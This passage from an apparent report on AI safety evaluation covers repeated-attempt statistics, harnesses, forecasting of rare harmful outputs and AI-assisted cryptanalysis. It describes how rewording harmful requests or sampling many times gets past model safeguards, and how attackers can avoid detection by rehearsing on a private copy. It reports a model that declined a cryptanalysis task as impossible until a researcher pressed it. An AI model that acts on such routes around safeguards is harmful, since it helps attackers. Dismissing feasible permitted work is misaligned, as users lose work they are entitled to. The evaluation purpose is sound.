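The formula is correct for a single task if *p* is the success rate on that task, but not if *p* is an average over many tasks. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) specifies that repeated answers to a question are independent only given that question's own success probability. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) infers that the formula, applied with an average rate, gives an upper bound on the share of tasks solved, and that some tasks may remain unsolved however many attempts are made.

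An evaluator can express the loss by converting the attempts into a smaller number of independent ones. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, counts the first attempt in full and the *i*-th attempt as only i^(−κ) of an attempt, where κ controls how quickly new attempts become redundant. By this measure, 10,000 attempts count as about 200 independent ones if κ is 0.5 and about ten if κ is 1. Levi treats this as a convenient description and doesn't claim that models work this way, so an evaluator would have to estimate κ from data.

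A blind spot may also come from a particular wording of the task rather than from the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that the open model Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. Trying each of the 25 wordings a few times would probably produce a harmful answer, even though repeating the original request a million times probably would not. Repeated tests are therefore most informative when they vary the prompt, the starting point and, if possible, the model.

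### Attempts that nobody can repeat

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the searcher free to try again. Suppose that each failure carries a probability *c* that someone notices and puts a stop to the attempts. The series then ends in either success or discovery, and it ends in success with probability

p / (p + c(1 − p))

If defenders catch one failure in twenty, a searcher with a *p* of one in a million succeeds in about one series in 50,000, no matter how many attempts it is willing to make. The careless searcher at depth 40, whose *p* is 1.6%, still succeeds in a quarter of its series. Monitoring adds a lot of protection when success is already rare, but much less when success takes only a few dozen attempts. An irreversible failure, such as one that destroys the target, has the same effect as a *c* of 1 and limits the searcher to a single attempt.

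This protection covers only failures that defenders can see. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the target may fail thousands of times before making a single attempt on the real one. Catching one user also doesn't stop the others, so a developer who wants to know whether anyone will succeed has to add up all users' attempts.

### Why coverage rises slowly

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this measure, using models that are now outdated. The study gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automated tests to check the solutions. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system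 at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%.

The DeepSeek model needed only a few of those attempts to catch up with a stronger model. With the same supporting software, it solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts per issue, for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per issue, for $51.

The gains were still far smaller than the formula predicts. With the average rate of 15.9% as *p*, the formula gives coverage above 95% after 18 attempts. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula gives 86%. In many of these experiments, coverage roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts brings a similar proportional change.

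The power law looks odd because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential decline for individual problems and traced the power law to how difficulty varies across them. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts. After *k* attempts, most of the unsolved problems have success rates below roughly 1/k, and a benchmark with many very hard problems still has many of these left even when *k* is large.

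Suppose a model's success rate per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of problems. The average of (1 − p)^k, the failure rate after k attempts, is then 1/(k + 1), so the model still fails on 10% of the problems after 9 attempts, on 1% after 99 and on 0.1% after 999. By contrast, a single problem with a p of one half has a failure rate of about one in a thousand after only ten attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that failures decline as k^(−b) when the number of problems with success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that, under mild conditions, only such a distribution produces this decline.

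When *b* is small, failures decline very slowly, because halving them takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. Levi fitted a similar model to the results of Brown and colleagues and found exponents of around 0.35, so each halving takes about seven times as many attempts.

A slow curve for a whole benchmark doesn't show that a particular harm is unlikely. If the model's success rate at that harm is 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success, however many harder problems are in the benchmark. The slow curve is useful only for estimating what share of a large and varied collection of harms someone could find with a given number of attempts.

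Extending such a curve by eye is also risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that a line fitted to the first few attempts may capture a trend that disappears later. They instead estimate how success rates are spread across the problems and calculate coverage from that. They also use most of their test attempts on the hardest problems, because coverage at 10,000 attempts is the same whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75%. On the datasets they tried, their approach predicted coverage better than the earlier methods.

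Their method assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved and that each attempt starts from scratch. If the model can't solve some problems at all, the first assumption makes the forecast too high. For example, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of Brown and colleagues' competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, possibly because their training included little code. The second assumption makes the forecast too low for an agent that learns from its failures, since its success rate rises over repeated attempts.

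### A test on open mathematical problems

Researchers can measure current models in the same way on problems that nobody has solved, which rules out remembered answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks the result.

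In the main run, five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same version of GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different software around it. The results for all its attempts together were:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Counted in the $300 run |
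| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | | No |

The main run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Spending about eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions. But the attempts also differed in budget and setup, and the main run did solve Conjecture 1, though at too high a cost to count, so the totals overstate the effect of repetition alone. The size of each attempt matters too, which is why researchers report success in simulated cyberattacks against a token budget.

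Success rates varied widely between conjectures. The model solved conjectures 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repetition added nothing to the score there, but it solved 548 and 571 only because it had repeated attempts. Repeated attempts also didn't always produce new ideas. On a first look, the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, and the two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

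The 172 failures are stronger evidence about the other 56 conjectures as a group than about any one of them. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, about nine would have been expected to succeed. But no conjecture in this group had more than five completed attempts, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

By 29 October 2026, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. So twelve conjectures that no earlier attempt had solved were solved within two months, possibly with other models, methods or budgets. A list of solutions gives no success rate because it leaves out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call it "a numerator without a denominator". Still, the twelve solutions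 show that failure with one model and setup is weak evidence about how the next will do.

### Recognising a success

In both the software and the mathematics experiments, a verifier picked out the successes automatically. Without one, a person would have to look for a success by reading the outputs, and reading a million of them at a minute each would take nearly two years without a break. If each check requires a physical experiment, the search is limited by how many experiments people can run, and it hardly matters how easily the model can produce more candidates.

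Brown and colleagues measured this gap on mathematical word problems. Checked against an answer key, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Without the key, they chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because a more common wrong answer gets more votes.

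An unreliable verifier is much less useful when correct outputs are rare. Suppose that one output in a million is correct and the verifier accepts one incorrect output in a thousand. Among a million outputs, it will accept about a thousand incorrect ones and one correct one, and the searcher still has to tell them apart. Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

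Building a reliable verifier can also take more work than finding the answer. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the version that Lean could check ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. The difficulty of building a verifier can therefore provide a real safety margin against a user who wants a plan from the model and can't tell whether it will work. But many plans contain their own checks, such as a break-in where the intruder knows that a password works because the system lets them in.

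None of this helps against accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong records while tidying a database does the damage whether or not anyone, including the agent, recognises what happened. Every run of a similar task counts as an attempt, even though nobody intends harm. If one run in a million ends that way, ten million runs will produce ten accidents on average. The harmless runs don't look like failed attacks, so monitoring has no earlier failures to catch.

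### Showing that success is rare

Because *N* may be in the millions, a safety case that relies on weak search has to show that *p* is extremely small. Showing this by direct testing is expensive. If a model fails in all *N* runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value for which (1 − p)^N equals 0.05, or about 3/N. So 300 straight failures show only that *p* is below about 1%, which would still allow 100 harmful outcomes in 10,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs with no successes, which would cost $900 million at $300 per run, the price of an attempt on an Erdős problem.

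Extreme-value forecasting tries to avoid the need for a large test by extrapolating from the worst cases in a smaller one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour to each of several hundred queries. This probability is useful even when the behaviour never appears in the test, because a query that triggers it once in a thousand answers is more worrying than one that triggers it once in a billion.

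Next, they take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit that line and extend it. The worst query in a test of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-a-thousand case, and the extended line gives an estimate for the one-in-100,000 case expected in a larger deployment.

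They checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries about making dangerous substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction. When they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They never tested an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold, and they assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones, although attackers adapt their queries.

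Angell and colleagues work on the step before this, measuring a very small probability for a single query. Their tests on 313 harmful requests show why such measurements are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

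One method, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. The copy is the original model with a fixed pattern added to its internal signals as it runs. The method then weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's. For example, suppose the copy gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original was a thousand times less likely to write each one. Together they count as 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 harmful answers in 500 attempts, so the original's rate is about one in 10,000.

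These estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The direct counts stopped at 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm estimates of much lower probabilities, some of which were as low as five in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what is harmful. The tests covered only single answers that small models gave without written reasoning.

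Both studies mainly concern outputs that a model can usually produce but seldom does. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of particular harmful texts, along with answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Angell and colleagues measured harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts. When the task is to find a long combination, the model may attempt the search but be unable to find it. The statistical methods may also work for such searches, but the measured rates and accuracies don't apply to them.

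Applying these methods to combinatorial search also raises practical problems. Extreme-value forecasting can't extrapolate if the model never succeeds on any test task and the evaluator can measure only success or failure. Importance sampling needs an altered model that finds the combination more often, and making a model more compliant won't necessarily make it better at searching. If the altered model also never finds the combination, the estimate will be zero, which proves little.

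For a harm with known stages, an evaluator could instead start the model at the beginning of each stage, measure how often it gets to the next, and multiply the results. If a harm has four stages and the model gets through each 3% of the time, it will complete all four about once in 1.2 million attempts. A thousand runs per stage, or 4,000 in all, would be enough to estimate this rate roughly. The estimate depends on how closely the prepared starting points resemble the situations the model would reach by itself, and errors at each stage multiply. The estimate also covers only the route the evaluator has thought of, and every other route that works adds to the true probability.

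## How to test the model with memory, code and search programs

Memory, code and search programs change a model's chance of success on each attempt, while repeating the attempt does not. An evaluator therefore has to test the model with them and can't work out their effect from the results it gets without them. They are part of the harness, the program around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Every score on a long task measures the model and the harness together, because the harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see and what it can do next.

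The simplest aid is a record of what the model has already tried. On a combination lock whose dials don't click when set correctly, a record only halves the work. It helps far more when the dials do click, because a model that forgets which dials have clicked may turn them again and lose all its progress. Memory should therefore matter most on long tasks with plenty of feedback.

### A benchmark of unexplained games

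ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a task of this kind. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to infer both by acting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, though it tolerated lucky wins on the introductory levels.

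The score measures efficiency. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25% for it. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap on each game's score stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others in very few actions. To save money, the foundation stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for finishing a level is about 4%.

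A safety estimate should depend on whether a system finds solutions, but the score also depends on how efficiently it finds them. A system that finishes every level in three times as many actions as a human scores only 11%. Very low scores are easier to interpret. Each finished level earns at least about 4% of its weight, so a total score of 0.5% means that the system finished levels making up at most about an eighth of the total weight.

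The foundation divides the games into 25 public ones and two hidden sets of 55. It reports official scores only on the "semi-private" set, which it uses to test commercial models. The public games are easier, and developers can study them. These are the successive best official scores:

| Date | Model | Semi-private score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
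| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Progress wasn't steady. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, so neither beat the model that led at the benchmark's release. The Opus 5 result may understate the model's ability, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports testing it at only one reasoning setting. The last two rows show the same model in the same month, but only the first of them is comparable with the older scores. Later models have room to improve only on the Standard harness.

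### Two memory settings

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it.

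On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it published only the combined effect of the two settings, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

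GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, because the Opus 5 score comes from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes that comparison, but the 38.3% is evidence only of what memory did for GPT-5.6 Sol, not of which model was better.

ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, on the semi-private games. In its Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

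| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model in its developer's harness still beat its best score in the Standard harness, at a lower cost. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the improvement probably came from better handling of the history. An evaluator who tested only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that scores 98% at the same effort with better memory.

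These scores measure more than search, because a player has to discover the rules, guess the goal and then plan. Memory could help with all three. GPT-6 Astra also won without trying every sequence of moves. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had invented. Once it knew a rule, it could ignore every sequence the rule excluded, which eliminated most of the search space.

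### What counts as a fair harness

The foundation originally held that official scores should involve no special harness. It wanted to measure how a general system copes with something new, and a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. One of these harnesses, from a Duke University team, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

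OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that people use in practice, because no test measures a model in isolation. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, partly agreed. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings that every customer can switch on, provided that testers state the settings and the cost, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its Standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms, and its Provider Adapter, which it uses to test how well each model does with its developer's features.

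A safety evaluator, by contrast, needs to know whether anyone could get the harmful result. An attacker isn't bound by equal terms and may build the kind of custom harness that Chollet excludes. As *ARC-AGI-3* argues, the Duke result is poor evidence of general intelligence, but it strongly suggests that a model that scores zero on a particular task without a harness can succeed almost every time with one. The game that stayed at zero even with the harness also shows that an evaluator can't apply one average "harness bonus" to every task.

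### Programs that the model writes

A model that can run code doesn't have to keep track of a long search itself. It can write a short program that searches systematically. At a million combinations per second, the program would finish the 400-year search of the eight-dial safe in about three and a half hours.

Speed alone doesn't extend a blind search very far. With twenty options at each step, a program that runs a million times faster can search fewer than five steps further. The program also needs its own copy of the system it is trying to unlock. If it has to send each try to a real system that answers once a second, the search is still slow, even though code keeps it orderly.

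ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write such programs when it ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness with a code sandbox. In a maze-like game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote one to handle combat, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The model built a small simulation of the game without being given a solver, searched the simulation, and corrected it when the predictions were wrong.

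A model that can run a search program only has to write the program correctly, which changes what a test without tools can show.

### Planners and verifiers

Conventional solvers go further because they skip useless branches. The model then has to state the problem. In *LLM+P* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human-written formal description of the possible actions and an example of a translated problem. The model translated a new problem from English into the planner's language, Fast Downward searched for a plan, and the model translated the plan back into English. This combination solved most of the problems in several domains where GPT-4 alone usually failed to produce a workable plan. Many of the combination's failures came from the translation. For example, if the model left out the fact that two floor tiles were connected, the planner could not include a move between them.

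Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case for dividing the work between a language model and outside programs. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but are good at suggesting candidate plans and filling in background knowledge. In the paper's design, the model proposes a plan and outside programs test it. A controller sends any faults back to the model, which tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass every test, so their correctness depends on the tests and the description of the problem rather than on the model's reliability.

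With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the same kind of problem with meaningless names. Although a verifier can reject bad plans, the model still has to come up with a good one.

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan on their own has held up poorly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best planners overall in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Dividing the work between a model and a planner still makes sense, because planners remain well ahead in some domains, such as vehicle scheduling. An evaluator who withholds a planner in such a domain is measuring a weakness that any user could remove with free software.

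### Loops that keep the best attempts

A planner needs a full description of the problem. An evolutionary loop needs only a program that scores attempts. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on computer code. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats a cycle:

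1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, along with their scores, and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger, slower one supplies better ones.
3. The system runs the new programs, using cheap tests first to discard the obvious failures.
4. It adds the promising programs to the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

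The database keeps varied programs as well as the highest scorers. This helps when a model gets stuck near its first idea, a weakness that JafariRaviz and colleagues observed. The surrounding program records what the model has tried and determines when to give up on an approach, so the model doesn't have to.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's method from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. On two tasks, the researchers removed the evolutionary part, so that the model kept starting from the same initial program. The results got worse, which shows that the gain didn't come only from asking a good model many times.

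Suppose a solution requires ten improvements, and the model proposes the next one once in a hundred attempts. If the score rises after each improvement, the loop will need about 1,000 proposals. If the score rises only when all ten are in place, so the model has to propose them together, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. The loop therefore helps most when the score rises after each improvement. If the score leads the search towards a decoy, varied proposals may eventually move it away, but this isn't guaranteed.

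Similar loops also work on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. At the end of 2025, the best system with such a loop scored 54% at $30 per task, while the best commercial model without one scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize figures reposted by Longterm Wiki. The two used different underlying models, so the difference in scores isn't a measure of the loop's effect alone.

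### Larger steps

A harness can also shrink the search space by changing what counts as a step. In ARC-AGI-3, a click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so three clicks allow about 69 billion sequences. If the harness lists the ten objects on the screen and has the model choose among them, three clicks allow only 1,000. Ready-made routines reduce the number of choices the model must make in a row. Eight steps with twenty options each allow 25.6 billion sequences, but four two-step routines chosen from a menu of thirty allow only 810,000.

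The menu of larger steps contains its designer's knowledge of the problem, and sometimes that knowledge accounts for most of the success. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, without a large language model. A menu can also leave out the right move. If the right click is on an empty cell, a model that can only choose among ten objects will never find it. An evaluator should therefore test the larger steps alongside the basic ones and let the model use both.

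### Codes that resist search

Cryptography is the closest real case to Simon's safe. Cipher designers try to make the number of possible keys enormous and to ensure that a nearly correct key gives no sign of being close. If they succeed, trying keys faster won't break the cipher, so any successful attack has to exploit structure the designers missed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two such discoveries by Claude Mythos Preview. One concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model worked together in a harness with mathematical software and published papers, supervised by a researcher who wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. After about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing fees, they found an unexploited symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced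 the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the US standards competition.

Running several copies of the model seems to have helped. One copy rejected the key idea too early, a second found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. A single run that stopped at the first conclusion might have missed the idea. But Anthropic didn't publish a run without the harness, so we can't tell from this result how much the tools contributed.

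The other discovery was an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, in a weakened version with seven rounds instead of ten. The model first declined to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded a zero. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and later sent a few messages insisting on the original target, none with mathematical content. The resulting attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

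More recent work makes the search easier by supplying feedback that the full cipher does not give. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cryptanalysis, describes agents that first attack scaled-down versions, where a program can check every claim, and then try harder ones. It reports thirteen checkable results on AES and the hash function SHA-3, using both open and proprietary models, with little human help beyond choosing the targets and providing the computing power. Each version the agents break is a sign of progress, as long as the methods carry over to the next.

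None of this has broken the encryption in everyday use. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method, found with unreleased Claude models, for attacking the mathematics behind two encryption standards. It is faster than known methods only in theory. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a group of independent cryptographers estimated the number of operations needed to break the real versions, and that number has at least 302 digits. When a search space is very large, encryption can remain secure even after a very large improvement in search.

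Two days later, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity bodies. The agencies said that frontier models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems and acknowledged that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement confirms that governments take the discoveries seriously, but it is not evidence of what a harness adds, because the agencies name no model and describe no method. The NSA separately called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two judgements are compatible because an adversary can store encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

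### Where the tools run out

A solver needs a list of possible actions and their effects, and no reliable list exists for a plan that depends on how a particular group of people will react. A model can write a list anyway, but the solver will then find plans that work in the model's description and may not work in reality. GPT-6 Astra could correct its simulations because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and respond to every action. ARC Prize warns that these games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

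A loop that keeps the best attempts has no basis for choosing among them when every failure looks the same. Failures look the same in the hidden condition of the experiment by JafariRaviz and colleagues, and in attacks on a well-designed cipher at full strength. The evaluator should still look for a substitute score, such as success on a smaller version of the problem, before concluding that none exists.

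Slow or expensive trials limit search even when a problem has a clear score. One trial a week allows about fifty in a year. If each candidate has a 1% chance of working, fifty trials give about a 40% chance of success, but if each has a one-in-a-million chance, they give only about one in 20,000. Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope for this reason. Checking can also be slow without a physical experiment. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

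These limits are part of the task, so they may last longer than a model's poor memory. But a simulator can replace many physical trials, and a partial score may come from an unexpected source. Anyone who relies on such a limit should have someone try to get around it.

### A protocol for the tests

The evaluator should begin with the problems from the unaided test and add the tools one at a time, so that each change in the score has a known cause:

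| Setup | What a gain would indicate |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | Baseline |
| Full history, retained reasoning and compaction | The model was losing track of earlier work |
| A sandbox for code | It can write a search that it can't carry out itself |
| A solver or planner | It can state the problem correctly |
| A loop that scores and keeps attempts | Partial success leads towards the goal |
| Higher-level actions | Most of the difficulty was in routine steps |
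| Everything together | The tools make up for one another's gaps |

The memory settings should at least match those in the developer's own products. The evaluator should also repeat the test with the same tools and a much weaker model. If the score hardly changes, the tools are doing the searching, and restricting the stronger model won't preserve the margin. For dangerous tasks, the evaluator can substitute harmless problems with the same structure and run them in an isolated environment.

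The builders should put as much effort into the harness as the most capable plausible user would. For a casual user, that may be an afternoon with standard software. For a well-funded group, judging by the cryptographic work, it seems to be at least a week of a skilled person's time and $100,000 per target. Part of the effort should go into pressing the model to keep trying, since it may solve a task after a few firm messages even if it first responded that the task was impossible. The builders should work on one set of problems and measure on another that they haven't seen, or they may build something like the replay program that scores 100%. They can reasonably stop when several serious changes in a row bring no improvement, but not just because the budget has run out while the score is still rising.

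The main result should be the success rate of the best setup, reported with its tools, reasoning effort, cost and amount of human help. An average over setups would be misleading, because an attacker will use the one that works. For the same reason, the report should give the best setup for each task as well as the best one overall. It can also include efficiency scores, but they shouldn't replace the share of problems solved.

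When an evaluator tests many setups and picks the best, its score partly reflects luck. If twenty setups each have a true success rate of 10% and each tries twenty problems, at least one will probably score 25% or more by chance. The evaluator should therefore rerun the best setup on fresh problems and report that result, along with the number of setups tried.

The report should include results from custom harnesses even if no customer has access to one yet. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside harnesses into the models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to a trained ability. A capability that now needs a custom harness may therefore be available in the model alone next year.

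## How to allow for further reasoning training

A harness supplies search habits without changing the model, but developers also keep training their models, which can build in those habits. Reasoning training matters most here. It is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct results after long written reasoning. An evaluator needs to know how much of a test result will still hold for a version released months later.

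### How a reward for results can teach search

An earlier way to teach a model to search was to have it copy a search program. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) recorded the steps of A∗, a standard algorithm that always explores the position with the lowest estimated total distance to the goal. A small transformer trained on these logs, which included failed paths, learned to write out the same kind of search before giving its answer. The researchers then had it solve each training puzzle several times, kept every optimal solution whose log was shorter than the original, and trained it again on those. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A∗.

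On more than 90% of the test mazes, the models also wrote out searches thousands of tokens long without one wrong token. For a search of 2,000 tokens, that requires an accuracy of about 99.995% per token. So accumulated errors don't have to ruin a long written search, at least in a narrow domain where the model has been trained heavily.

Reasoning training doesn't require recorded examples of good searches. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The training program then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to do what it did in the failed ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that under GRPO, a common version of this method, a single habit grows stronger if it appears in a larger share of the successes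 than of the failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts at a problem, and it backtracks from a dead end in 3 of the 4 successes but only 3 of the 12 failures. Because backtracking is more common in the successes, training will make the model do it more often, although nobody told it to backtrack or graded individual steps. Training can reinforce checking partial results and noting failed ideas in the same way. If all 16 attempts fail, however, the model learns nothing from that problem because there are no successes to compare with the failures.

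Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a simple transformer can learn a complete search method from such rewards. The model moves through a hidden tree, one branch down or up at a time, and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. It has two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve relevant entries from earlier text. One head learns to find the branches the model has already tried at the current fork and makes it avoid them. The other learns to recognise a dead end and sends the model back up.

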